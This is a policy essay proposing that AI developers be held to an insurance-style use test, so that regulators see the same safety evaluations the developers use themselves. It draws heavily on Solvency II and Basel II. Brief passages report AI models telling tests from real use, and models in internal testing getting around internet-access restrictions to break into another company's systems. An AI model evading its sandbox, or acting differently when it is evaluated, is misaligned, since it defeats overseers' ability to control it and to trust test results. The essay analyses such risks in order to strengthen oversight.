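# Requiring AI developers to show regulators the safety evaluations they use themselves

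## Insurers' risk models and AI developers' safety evaluations

Under the use test in European and British insurance regulation, an insurer may calculate the capital it must hold with its own risk model only if it also relies on that model to run its business. A risk model is a statistical model of the insurer's possible losses. Banks face a similar condition. A comparable rule for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would require them to show regulators the safety tests they base their own decisions on when building, using and releasing AI models.

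### Why insurers hold capital

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so it sets aside resources, called technical provisions, for the claims it expects. A bad storm season, a fall in share prices or an unforeseen rise in life expectancy can push costs above these provisions. For this reason, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2025) explains, insurers must hold capital on top of the assets that cover their obligations to policyholders.

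Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rulebook since January 2016, determines the size of that buffer, mainly through the Solvency Capital Requirement. The legal text, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, defines this as the value-at-risk of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent over one year. Own funds are roughly assets minus liabilities. The requirement is the smallest amount for which the probability of a larger fall in own funds over the next twelve months is no more than 0.5 per cent, so a larger loss should occur about once in 200 years. The calculation covers underwriting, market, credit and operational risk, both on existing policies and on those the firm expects to write in the coming year. It excludes reputational damage and the consequences of strategic decisions.

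Britain kept the same standard after leaving the European Union. According to *The Standard Formula* (Chaplin and Adams, 2024), if an insurer's capital falls below the Solvency Capital Requirement, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers) can intervene in the running of the firm. If capital falls below the much lower Minimum Capital Requirement, the regulator can withdraw the firm's authorisation and close it to new business.

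Estimating a one-in-200-year loss is hard because no relevant record goes back that far. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, points out that 200 years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars and cars did not exist. A supervisor who waits for outcomes will also learn very little about whether an estimate was sound. Suppose the true chance that an insurer's losses will exceed its capital requirement is one in 50 each year, four times what the law allows. If the years are independent, the insurer still has about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a breach.

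### The standard formula and the internal model

Insurers can calculate their capital requirement in two ways. The default is the regulator's standard formula. It applies prescribed shocks to the firm's balance sheet, such as a 25 per cent fall in the value of property and a 39 per cent fall, adjusted up or down for market conditions, in the value of ordinary holdings of shares listed in developed countries. It then combines the resulting losses using fixed correlations, because they are unlikely to all occur at once. Two risks of €100 million each, with a correlation of 0.25, produce a combined charge of about €158 million (the square root of 100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) instead of €200 million. The formula then adds a separate charge for operational risk.

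An insurer can instead ask its supervisor to approve its own risk model, which the law then calls an internal model. *Model use and misuse* (Rule, 2019), a speech by the Bank of England's executive director of insurance supervision, describes how one typically works at a life insurer. The firm draws up its current balance sheet. For each material risk, such as interest rates, property prices or longevity, it estimates a distribution of outcomes over one year, and it assesses how far the risks depend on one another. It then estimates the effect of many combinations of these outcomes on its assets and liabilities. The full valuation is too slow to repeat often enough, so the modellers fit simpler equations to the results and run hundreds of thousands of scenarios through them. The capital requirement is the loss at the 99.5th percentile of the resulting distribution.

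Each of these steps involves judgement, and according to the IMF's *Insurance Micro and Macroprudential Supervision* (2025), insurers that write more than half of European premiums use an internal model. At the end of 2023, four insurance groups and 82 individual insurers had a full internal model. Another 27 groups and 66 individual insurers had a partial one, which covers only some risks or some companies in a group.

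Insurers make the effort partly because their own models can fit their business better than the standard formula. Insurance Europe's *Internal models* (2018), a publication by the trade body's board of large reinsurers, gives the example of motor insurance. Results have historically swung much more in Britain than in Germany, but the standard formula applies one volatility figure to every market, so it must misjudge at least one of the two. A firm with its own model can use figures from the business it writes and account for the benefit of spreading its risks across countries and product lines. Rule, speaking for the supervisor, accepted the general point that no single formula can work well for every insurer.

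The other reason is money. The IMF reports that internal models generally produce lower capital requirements than the standard formula, with results for insurers of the same type ranging from small increases to very large reductions. A lower requirement can be legitimate, since the standard formula suits some businesses badly, particularly reinsurers. But the wide spread makes it hard to tell whether a model measures risk more accurately or just produces a result that suits the insurer.

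That difficulty worries supervisors because shareholders judge an insurer by its return on equity. A firm that earns £10 million on £100 million of capital returns 10 per cent. If it persuades its supervisor that £80 million is enough and pays out the difference, the return rises to 12.5 per cent without any improvement in the business. Rule noted that in a competitive market this can look easier than raising profits. He also described a subtler problem, selectivity, in which a firm updates its risk model where it has overestimated a risk but not where it has underestimated one. There were early signs of this pattern. Compliance Monitor's *One year into Solvency II, BoE re-thinks "intrusive approach" to model approval* reported that, after the regime's first year, British firms had proposed considerably more changes that reduced capital than changes that raised it. Those figures don't show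 whether the firms were being selective or their risks had really fallen.

Supervisors therefore attach conditions to approval. Some cover the model's statistics, documentation and independent checking. Another, the use test, requires the model to play an important part in the firm's risk management, decisions and allocation of capital. Insurance Europe's reinsurers say that banks in 2008 instead treated financial models as tools for calculating regulatory capital and did not use the results properly in making decisions. The reinsurers had an interest in drawing that contrast, as they were defending their own models against restrictions that regulators were then placing on banks. Still, they describe a model that exists only for the regulator, and a use test for AI would have to prevent the same arrangement with safety evaluations.

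### What a safety evaluation measures

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as an assessment of the capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts of an AI model or system. An evaluation may test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks by itself, or whether a determined user can get around its safeguards.

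*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models from several companies, describes the main evaluation methods. The least laborious is a set of questions or tasks that are graded automatically. In agent evaluations, testers give the AI model tools and a longer assignment, such as finding a hidden string of text on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists probe the AI model by hand. The most laborious method is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with the AI model and with existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests take days, and the most intensive work takes several weeks. Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help to cause a mass-casualty attack, so evaluators often measure a harmless stand-in and must then show that it tracks the real danger.

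An evaluation's result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting an AI model's best performance. They can refine the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, or build software that gives it tools and repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than moving from one version of a model to another.

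*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's score is therefore best read as a lower bound, because someone with better software, more computing power or a better intuition for the AI model's strengths may get more out of it. (Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers practise on the tasks they later use for measurement.) A developer that tests with only modest effort can obtain a reassuring score without falsifying anything. Some developers promise to match the resources of likely attackers, but such promises can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75 per cent for its commitment on this point and noted that the developer could have given specifics, such as the computing power used for further training.

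### From results to decisions

Evaluations affect a developer's conduct only if the developer acts on the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) described an early version of a process for doing this, in which results feed into a risk assessment, the assessment informs or binds decisions about training, deployment and security, and the developer reports the results and the assessment to outsiders. Many developers have since written such a process into a safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards or limits. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. For example, a developer may commit to tightening security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests find that an AI model can meaningfully help novices create and use certain weapons.

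METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine defined capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. Seven addressed the need to elicit an AI model's full capabilities. The frameworks have at least sometimes affected what companies do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new AI models had crossed a threshold. The same report notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited, and that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation or nuclear power. An insurer's supervisor can compare every internal model against the same 99.5 per cent standard, whereas most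 AI thresholds are verbal descriptions, which leaves more room for argument about whether a result has crossed one.

People also see very different amounts of the evidence. The staff who run an evaluation have the full record, including the settings they tried and the attempts that failed. At some developers, an internal panel considers safety before a release, and boards or advisory committees may have oversight. Outside testers such as the AI Security Institute run their own evaluations, often to tight deadlines before a launch, and usually know less about the AI model's design than its developers do. The public gets a system card, which summarises the model's training, test results and limitations. Regulators in some places now have a legal right to certain information, but Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers generally had limited information about how developers test and monitor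 their models.

The timing of evaluations leaves another gap, because developers often use AI models in their own work before releasing them to the public, or without releasing them at all. An evaluation completed just before public release comes too late to inform the decision to start using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists several risks of internal use, including theft of the model, misuse by employees, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals inside the company. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

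### Compliance-only evaluations

A compliance-only evaluation is a safety evaluation that a developer runs to satisfy a regulator and that doesn't affect the developer's decisions. One way to recognise such an evaluation is to ask whether a different result would have changed only the regulatory filing.

A developer might give a regulator an AI model's score on a fixed set of biology questions, asked using plain prompts. In the same month, its own safety team might train a copy of the model further, connect it to laboratory software and have biologists probe it for three weeks, and management might choose the safeguards based on those results. Both sets of results may be accurate, and the developer may even be acting responsibly, but the regulator is looking at the weaker test. Nobody inside the company depends on that test, so staff have little reason to notice when it goes out of date.

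Auditors or whistleblowers may be able to show that a report is false if the developer altered a score before filing it or concealed a run that it had to disclose. But an accurately reported evaluation that was run only for compliance can pass any audit that compares the filing with the test records.

An invalid test, one that fails to measure the danger in question, is a separate problem, because a developer can rely on it in good faith, just as an insurer can run its business on a flawed risk model. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have more often been able to tell a test from real use, so good behaviour under test may not carry over. Making a firm use a test does not make the test valid, although people who depend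 on a result may have more reason to look for its faults.

A developer can also run a sound evaluation, show the result to the managers in charge, and release the AI model anyway. In that case the managers considered the evidence and overruled it, whereas a compliance-only evaluation plays no part in the decision. The distinction can blur in practice. If managers overrule every unwelcome result, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the evaluations had any part in their decisions.

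A use test is meant to stop a developer from filing one set of safety evaluations with the regulator and relying on another for its own decisions. Whether it could do so depends first on what the use test for insurers requires.

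## What the insurance use test requires

### The rule for banks

Insurance supervisors borrowed the use test from banking. Basel II, the capital standard that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004, let a bank use its own estimates to calculate how much capital to hold against its loans. For each borrower or group of borrowers, the bank estimates the probability of default, the share of the loan it would lose in a default and the amount outstanding at the time, and it needs less capital when these estimates are lower.

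Paragraph 444 of the standard requires the estimates to play an "essential role" in approving loans, managing risk, allocating capital within the bank and governing it. A bank may not design and run a rating system exclusively to qualify for this treatment, which would be the banking counterpart of a compliance-only evaluation. It may use different figures for different purposes if it documents the difference and shows its supervisor that it is reasonable. For example, the capital rules use annual probabilities of default, but the price of a five-year loan should reflect the chance of default over all five years. If the chance of default is 1 per cent a year, the five-year chance is about 4.9 per cent.

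The Basel Committee's newsletter *The IRB Use Test* (2006) gives supervisors' reasons for the test. (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based", the standard's name for this approach.) A bank that uses its estimates only to calculate regulatory capital may try to minimise that capital instead of measuring risk accurately, and it has less reason to keep the estimates up to date. If the bank also relies on the estimates for its own decisions, it automatically has an incentive to maintain their quality.

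The newsletter set out four principles. The bank must show that it meets the test, though it can do so largely with documents it already has. Its use of the estimates must be substantial enough to put continuous pressure on their quality, but they need not play the main role in every process. Where internal and regulatory figures differ, the bank can reassure its supervisor by showing clear links between them, such as common data, shared computer systems or similar methods. Finally, the bank and its supervisor should judge compliance as a whole and give more weight to more important processes, so a shortfall in one process does not by itself mean failure.

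The Committee also listed warning signs, two of which are direct signs that a bank keeps separate figures for its regulator. One is that the regulatory estimates rest on poorer data than the bank's internal estimates. The other is that the rating system produces artificially low capital requirements at odds with the bank's own approach to measuring credit risk. The principles are still current, and *Credit risk* (2026), a chapter of the consolidated guidelines the Basel Committee published in January 2026, restates them.

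### The legal conditions for insurers

Article 120 of the European Union's Solvency II Directive (*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) sets out the insurance use test. It requires an insurer to demonstrate that its internal model is "widely used in and plays an important role in" its system of governance, particularly in risk management, decision-making, and the assessment and allocation of capital. Capital here means both the legally required amount and economic capital, which is the amount the insurer itself estimates it needs.

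The insurer must also show that it calculates its Solvency Capital Requirement about as often as it uses the model for other purposes. A firm that uses the model every month to guide its investments would struggle to justify calculating the requirement only once a year. The board is responsible for the model's design and operation, and for ensuring that it continues to reflect the firm's risks.

Articles 223 to 227 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) set out the detailed requirements. Article 223 is the most relevant to the problem of two sets of figures. When the supervisor asks, the insurer must explain the different ways it uses the model and how it keeps the outputs consistent across those uses. If it decides not to use the model in some part of its governance, particularly for a material risk, it must explain that decision too.

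Under Article 224, the model has to fit the business. Its methods should reflect the nature, scale and complexity of the risks, and its outputs should agree with the insurer's internal and external reports. The results must also be detailed enough to help with management decisions, with separate figures for at least each line of business, category of risk and major business unit. A single figure for the whole company wouldn't help the head of motor insurance manage that line, though it might satisfy a regulator. The insurer has to adjust the model when its activities change.

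Under Article 225, directors and senior managers must be able to show, on request, that they understand how the model's parts fit together and relate to the business, which risks it covers and leaves out, what general method it uses, what its limitations are, and how much it reduces the total for diversification across risks. Managers need more detailed knowledge of the parts that concern their own area.

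The core of the test is the list of nine conditions in Article 226. An insurer must meet all nine to satisfy the standard of wide use and an important role. Three of them concern decisions. The model must support relevant decisions, including the choice of business strategy. The board must regularly discuss and review the model and its results. The insurer must also use the model to assess how a significant proposal would change its risks, its expected profit and the variability of that profit. For instance, an insurer considering selling flood cover for the first time should run the new policies through the model before committing to them.

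Another four conditions concern the model's role in risk management. The model must cover every material and quantifiable risk within its scope. The insurer must take its outputs into account when setting risk limits and deciding how to reduce risk, for example by buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Internal risk reports must include the relevant outputs. The insurer must act on the size and ranking of the risks "where relevant". Under the last two conditions, the insurer must correct the model as soon as possible when validation (regular checking of the model) shows that it breaches the legal standards, and must update the model when the insurer's risk management changes.

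Many of these conditions are open to argument, because a manager can take a number "into account" and then ignore it. The requirement that results trigger action is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Article 232, one of the statistical standards, adds a useful cross-check by requiring the model's ranking of risks to match the way the insurer allocates capital. If the model ranks storms as a bigger danger than motor claims and the insurer's internal allocation reverses that order, the allocation needs correcting.

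Article 227 relaxes the rule on frequency. Between formal calculations, an insurer may rerun only part of the model and reuse earlier results for the rest, if it can show that a full run would not give a materially different result.

### Why supervisors wanted real use

CEIOPS (2009), the committee of European insurance supervisors that EIOPA later replaced, gave the reasoning behind these articles in its advice to the European Commission. It argued that a supervisor has no reason to trust a model that the insurer does not trust enough to use. It based its advice on what it called the foundation principle, that an insurer's use of the model must be "sufficiently material to result in pressure to improve the quality" of the model.

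This quality pressure is the incentive a firm has to keep a model accurate because its own decisions depend on it. An underwriter who loses customers because the model makes their policies look too risky has a reason to question its assumptions. So does an investment manager whose limits seem out of line with the market. CEIOPS noted that the pressure may come from outside the modelling team. It also wanted supervisors to consult the foundation principle whenever a more specific one was unclear.

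It also described signs that quality pressure is absent. The insurer may calculate the model's outputs for the regulator and have little reason of its own to care about them. Its ordinary processes may be unlikely to detect a decline in the model's accuracy, or it may have no procedure for improving the model. The results may also look low compared with the insurer's own risk and solvency assessment, a periodic review of its risks and capital needs, with no satisfactory explanation.

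CEIOPS therefore concluded that an insurer must have "one and only one modelling framework". The framework can contain many tools, such as one that traders use daily and another that risk managers run less often, but the insurer must be able to reconcile their outputs with the decisions it takes. An insurer cannot pass the use test with one framework for its decisions and another for regulatory capital.

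This is a very direct remedy for double bookkeeping, but the final regulation is softer. Articles 223 to 227 contain neither the foundation principle nor the demand for a single framework. They rely instead on the insurer's explanation of how its outputs stay consistent. An insurer with two unrelated frameworks would struggle to provide one, but a supervisor who suspects a double set of figures still has to judge how good the explanation is, which is harder than enforcing a prohibition.

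### Why there is no list of compulsory uses

CEIOPS considered a simpler design, in which the law would list the purposes for which every insurer had to use its model. It thought a list would be objective and fairly easy to apply, and would lead supervisors in different countries to the same decisions. The committee drafted one that included designing the reinsurance programme, setting risk limits, pricing products and planning the business.

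CEIOPS concluded from the draft that a compulsory list would not work. It would have had to define each use, set a criterion for compliance and measure the use's importance, perhaps as a percentage of the capital requirement, and nobody could foresee every situation. The right uses also depend on the business. A life insurer typically needs its model to match long-term investments to long-term promises, whereas a general insurer, with simpler investments, relies on it more when buying reinsurance. A survey by the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, found wide variation even among 18 firms that CEIOPS expected to be among the more sophisticated in the market. With a compulsory list, many insurers would have had to either use the model where it was unsuitable, and risk bad decisions, or give up on approval.

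More fundamentally, CEIOPS objected that prescribing the uses would weaken the stake in the model that the use test is supposed to give the insurer, because the insurer would be less likely to build a model that serves its own purposes. CEIOPS also rejected a purely case-by-case approach, because supervisors would probably have reached inconsistent decisions. It settled on principles, and admitted that they would involve more discretion than a list and require a lot of communication between supervisors in the early years.

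CEIOPS arrived at the nine principles below the foundation principle by asking what the most important uses on its draft list had in common. Most of these principles have a recognisable successor in the law.

| Principle in the 2009 advice | Nearest provision in the final law |
|---|---|
| 1. The board and senior managers can demonstrate that they understand the model | Article 225 |
| 2. The model fits the business | Article 224 |
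| 3. The insurer uses the model to support and verify decisions | Article 226, on supporting decisions and assessing proposals |
| 4. The model covers enough risks to be useful | Article 226, on coverage of material risks |
| 5. The model's design helps the insurer to analyse business decisions | Article 224, on detailed outputs |
| 6. The insurer integrates the model widely with risk management | Article 226, on limits, reports and action |
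| 7. The insurer uses the model to improve its risk management | No direct counterpart |
| 8. That integration has a consistent basis for all uses | Article 223 |
| 9. The insurer calculates its requirement from a full run at least once a year, and again after significant changes | Articles 120 and 227, on frequency |

### Departures and differences

The use test allows managers to depart from the model's results. CEIOPS said it did not expect the model to run the business, and in its formal advice it told insurers not to follow the output without question. Decision-makers should know the model's shortcomings and allow for them. A board that studies a result, finds that the model handles a new type of policy badly and decides not to follow the result still counts as using the model under the rule.

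In its discussion, CEIOPS expected an insurer to document its reasons fully whenever a major decision went against the model's results, and said that such a departure would not necessarily mean failing the test. It also wanted the reasons recorded when a decision agreed with the model. That record is valuable because managers can easily cite a convenient result after deciding on other grounds. But the formal recommendation was weaker and said only that insurers "may" document these reasons. Articles 223 to 227 require an insurer to explain why it leaves the model out of part of its governance, but they do not separately require it to record why a particular decision went against the model.

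An insurer may also use different figures for different purposes. A group with companies in several countries may value the same policies under local accounting rules, international standards and Solvency II, and it may need all three for different decisions. Economic capital need not equal the legal requirement. Article 122 of the directive lets an insurer use a different time period or measure of risk internally, as long as it can still derive a capital requirement that protects policyholders equally well. For example, an insurer that wants a strong credit rating might plan for a one-in-2,000-year loss and take the one-in-200-year figure from the same distribution. In such cases, CEIOPS asked insurers to know where the differences come from and be able to reconcile the figures.

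### The evidence a supervisor looks for

A supervisor cannot observe every decision, so it has to look in the firm's ordinary records for evidence that the firm used the model. CEIOPS particularly emphasised board minutes, which should show that directors discussed the model and its results. The supervisor can read them alongside the reports the board received. CEIOPS also mentioned product pricing, the design of the reinsurance programme, targets for return on capital, and risk limits derived from the model's outputs.

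Another suggestion was a self-assessment, in which the insurer sends a questionnaire to everyone responsible for using the model's results, asking how they could use them, how they do use them, and why. People who rely on the results should be able to answer easily, so the supervisor may take vague answers as a sign that the respondent doesn't rely on them.

Some of these records are more convincing than others. Minutes can show that directors discussed a number without showing that it mattered, and a self-assessment is only the firm's own account. A risk limit or a price is better evidence, because the supervisor can trace it back to the model and check whether it changed when the model's results changed. In banks, the Basel Committee looked for signs that staff had challenged the accuracy of the estimates, which is good evidence of use because people seldom argue over a number that doesn't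 affect them.

Pay is a more ambiguous sign. A firm that bases bonuses on the model's results is certainly using them. But CEIOPS warned of a conflict of interest when the senior managers who set the model's parameters are paid according to its outputs. Using the model this way gives those managers a reason to adjust it in their favour and doesn't make it more accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer expects its commercial property business to earn £12 million next year and wants every line of business to return at least 15 per cent on its capital. The internal model approved by the regulator assigns the business £60 million of capital, so the return is 20 per cent and the business meets the target. But the pricing team uses its own tool, which assigns £100 million. The return is then only 12 per cent, and the business misses the target.

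Without a use test, the insurer could report the £60 million to the regulator and act on the £100 million. It would raise prices or write fewer policies because its staff did not believe the reported figure, but its policyholders' protection would still depend on that figure.

The use test requires the insurer to explain the £40 million gap. Suppose £25 million of it arises because the pricing tool uses a stricter confidence level than 99.5 per cent. This difference is legitimate, so the insurer can document it and keep both figures. The other £15 million arises because the pricing team has newer claims data, which show larger losses than the internal model assumes. The law also requires the internal model to rest on current and credible information, so the insurer has to update it, with the supervisor's prior approval if the change is major. The regulatory figure then rises to £75 million,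 and the return on it drops to 16 per cent.

The investigation might instead have shown that the pricing tool was wrong, in which case the insurer would have corrected it and perhaps lowered its prices. The use test does not determine in advance which figure is right, or what to do about a business that meets the hurdle on only one basis. The managers may keep that business because, say, the same customers buy more profitable cover elsewhere in the group. They should then be able to show that they considered the 12 per cent and why they accepted it.

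An insurer could instead use £60 million for every purpose. Its figures would then be consistent, but they might all be wrong, and the test depends on quality pressure to expose that. If the insurer believed £60 million was enough, it could cut its prices until the business earned £9 million and still report a return of 15 per cent. If the business really needed £100 million, the true return would be 9 per cent, and the insurer would be attracting customers by undercharging them for the risk. Its shareholders would have good reason to want the error found. But large property losses are rare, so the error might take many years to come to light, and until then the managers of the business might prefer a figure that made their results look better.

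### The law in the European Union and Britain

The text of Article 120 on the *Use test* page of EIOPA's online rulebook is the same as in 2009. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Union's latest revision of Solvency II, amends Articles 112 and 122 but not Article 120. Under the amended Article 112, insurers with an approved internal model must estimate what the standard formula would require and send the estimate to their supervisor every two years, or more often if the supervisor asks. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/2* (2025), the directive entered into force on 28 January 2025. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to write it into national law, and it applies from the following day.

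The Commission has also revised the delegated regulation. Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision* gives 18 February 2026 as the amending text's publication date. The wording of Articles 223 to 227 described above predates that publication.

In April 2026, EIOPA proposed cutting back 13 sets of guidelines in its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026). Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, counted about 83 of 294 guidelines that would be deleted, including some on internal models. The revised set would take effect on 30 January 2027. Actuaries objected to several of the deletions, including that of a guideline reminding insurers to consider the one-year horizon when they use their models. EIOPA had justified some cuts by saying that supervisors already followed the practice. The Actuarial Association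 of Europe replied in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that supervisors might follow it because a guideline told them to, and that the habit could fade as staff changed. This concern has some force for the use test, which leaves so much to supervisors' judgement.

Britain has rewritten its version of the use test. As the PRA's *Use Test* shows, the regulator's rulebook previously did little more than restate Article 120, and inherited EU law supplied the detail. The PRA's *Review of Solvency II* (2024) describes how those inherited requirements were moved into the rulebook, and the new rules on internal models took effect on 31 December 2024.

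The current text, in the PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement*, still requires insurers to use the model widely and give it an important role, and in places it is stricter than the EU regulation. An insurer that leaves the model out of part of its governance must notify the PRA and justify the decision. The insurer must also ensure that the model's outputs are consistent across different uses, whereas the EU text requires it to explain how it does so. The people who run the firm must know about the main expert judgements behind the model's assumptions.

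An insurer may now apply for approval even if its model fails some of the requirements, provided it identifies those requirements and explains the failure. The PRA can respond with a safeguard, meaning a restriction or extra requirement that offsets the weakness, and the insurer must then make all reasonable efforts to fix the weakness.

The PRA did not include all nine conditions of Article 226 in its use-test chapter. The chapter no longer has a separate rule on regular board discussion of the results, for example. It does have a separate rule on acting on the results, which is stricter than the original condition. A model does not count as widely used if its measurements and ranking of risks fail to trigger "timely and appropriate risk management actions" where these are relevant. A British insurer can therefore hold and document discussions about its model for years and still fail the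 test because it did not act on the results.

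## The case for a use test on AI safety evaluations

An official who receives a safety evaluation can rarely tell how hard the testers tried, but can more easily find out whether the developer acted on the result. A developer might rely on an evaluation to decide how tightly to guard an AI model, which employees may use it and when to release it. If that evaluation understates the danger, the developer may suffer a theft, an accident on its own network or an embarrassing withdrawal of the product. That the developer is willing to take this risk is evidence that it believes the result. An evaluation done only for compliance provides no such evidence, because the developer loses nothing if it is wrong.

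Bank supervisors have long used this kind of evidence. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe the traditional credit scorecard as a short, stable list of weighted factors. Supervisors came to trust it by inspecting how the bank built it and how managers used it in their decisions. Juneja and Sane think AI disrupts this approach, because firms now rent their models and the models keep changing. Renting is hardly an issue for a company that builds its own AI models, but those models still change, so a regulator would need recent evidence of use.

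Developers also have their own reasons to want accurate results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer uses an evaluation to decide which systems its models may access, and the evaluation underrates such abilities, the developer can be hurt as well as outside victims.

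A developer with only one evaluation system can't show regulators a more lenient one. CEIOPS wanted the same for insurers when it called for a single modelling framework. A use test appeals to regulators because comparing two figures takes much less expertise than judging either of them. An official who doesn't know whether an AI model can complete 20 or 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks can still see that the developer's security team and regulatory team use different numbers, and ask why.

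People inside the company would benefit too. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may know little about how the company applies its safety framework. If the company uses the same evaluations for regulators and for its own decisions, a director who reads the regulatory filing sees the same results as the managers who approve a release.

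The developer would still design the tests, which matters because it knows its AI models best. Solvency II prescribes no particular method for an insurer's forecast of its losses, and an AI regulator could likewise leave the choice of tasks, tools and grading to the developer. Having the regulator set the requirements instead would take a lot of work. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving AI models in roughly the way American aviation authorities certify types of aircraft. The regulator would write a list of requirements for each AI model, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Two of the five main challenges the proposal lists are drawing up a specific and complete set of requirements and creating reliable experiments for them. A use test would let a regulator begin before anyone has solved these problems, and a developer could replace a test as soon as it no longer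 suited its AI models.

### How use changes the incentive

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to understate risk. Suppose a developer reports a risk that is x points below its true level, where a point might be one percentage point on a test of hacking ability. Each point of understatement is worth b to the developer, because a lower figure allows an earlier release or cheaper safeguards. The developer therefore gains b·x from understating the risk.

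The same understatement misleads the developer whenever its own decisions rest on the reported figure. Let u be the share of decisions that do, and let c measure how costly it is to decide on a wrong figure. The cost is then u·c·x²/2. Small errors rarely change a decision and large ones may change many, so the model squares x, which means that doubling the error quadruples the cost. The developer's net gain is:

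b·x − u·c·x²/2

One more point of understatement brings in b and costs u·c·x. The developer does best by stopping where the two are equal:

x = b/(u·c)

The table shows the results when b is £1 million per point and c is £0.5 million per point squared.

| Share of decisions resting on the figure (u) | Most profitable understatement (x) | Net gain to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 40 points | £20 million |
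| 10 per cent | 20 points | £10 million |
| 25 per cent | 8 points | £4 million |
| 50 per cent | 4 points | £2 million |
| 100 per cent | 2 points | £1 million |

If no decisions rest on the figure, u is zero and understating the figure doesn't harm the developer's own decisions. Only the fear of getting caught then limits the understatement, and a developer that accurately reports a weak test has little to fear. The understatement shrinks as u rises, but it doesn't reach zero even when every decision rests on the figure.

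Most of the improvement comes at low values of u. Raising u from 5 to 25 per cent removes 32 points of understatement, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent removes only two. A regulator would therefore gain more by ensuring that the developer uses the evaluation in a few important decisions than by pursuing every minor one. It should also weight decisions by how much the developer stands to lose. Otherwise, the developer could reach a high share by citing the evaluation in hundreds of routine approvals.

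The cost c includes only the developer's own losses. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients, and c includes that harm only if courts or customers make the developer pay for it. Stronger liability would raise c and so make a use test more effective.

Fines instead reduce the gain from understatement. If each point of understatement carries an expected fine of p (the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it), the most profitable understatement falls to (b − p)/(u·c). If half of all decisions rest on the figure, an expected fine of £400,000 per point cuts it from 4 points to 2.4. An expected fine of £1 million per point would remove the incentive, but only if the regulator could detect and punish understatement often enough, whereas a use test reduces the incentive even where detection is poor.

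### The nearest published proposals

Several writers have proposed supervising AI developers in ways close to a use test. Wills bases the proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* on bank supervision. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports and could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. They could start with informal advice and, if they found serious risks, delay a release, require changes or even revoke a licence.

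These powers would let supervisors learn of new capabilities that the company had not made public, and monitor how it used AI tools in its own work. Supervisors could also discover a second set of evaluations. But Wills does not include a duty to rely on the evaluations that a developer files, which a use test would add. Without that duty, a supervisor who found two sets would have grounds for concern but might not have found a breach.

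A use test would also give officials considerable discretion, since they would have to judge whether a developer's use of an evaluation is genuine. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills accepts such discretion only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective outweighs the risks of discretion, and where supervision could succeed. There is a good case that a use test meets the first condition, because a fixed list of tests goes out of date and a ban on false statements doesn't stop a developer from accurately reporting a weak evaluation. Whether it meets the last condition depends on how well supervisors can recognise genuine use.

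Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on Wills and finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, although nuclear accidents more obviously resemble AI catastrophes. Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standardised reports alone cannot keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry, and that regulators need continuous attention and deep knowledge of each company. A use test would need the same kind of supervision, because a supervisor who looked once a year might find that the developer had trained, deployed and replaced an AI model since the last visit.

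Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown of the Wharton School also draw on banking in *Supervising risk: A new deal for artificial intelligence* (2026). Conti-Brown argued for bank-style supervision and stress testing in the Knowledge at Wharton podcast *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026). *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a proposal by two Wharton professors, apparently the same pair. The professors call banks "too dynamic for one-time approval", note that examiners often work inside them, and suggest that industry fees could fund an AI risk supervisor. Its leaders would need Senate confirmation and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure.

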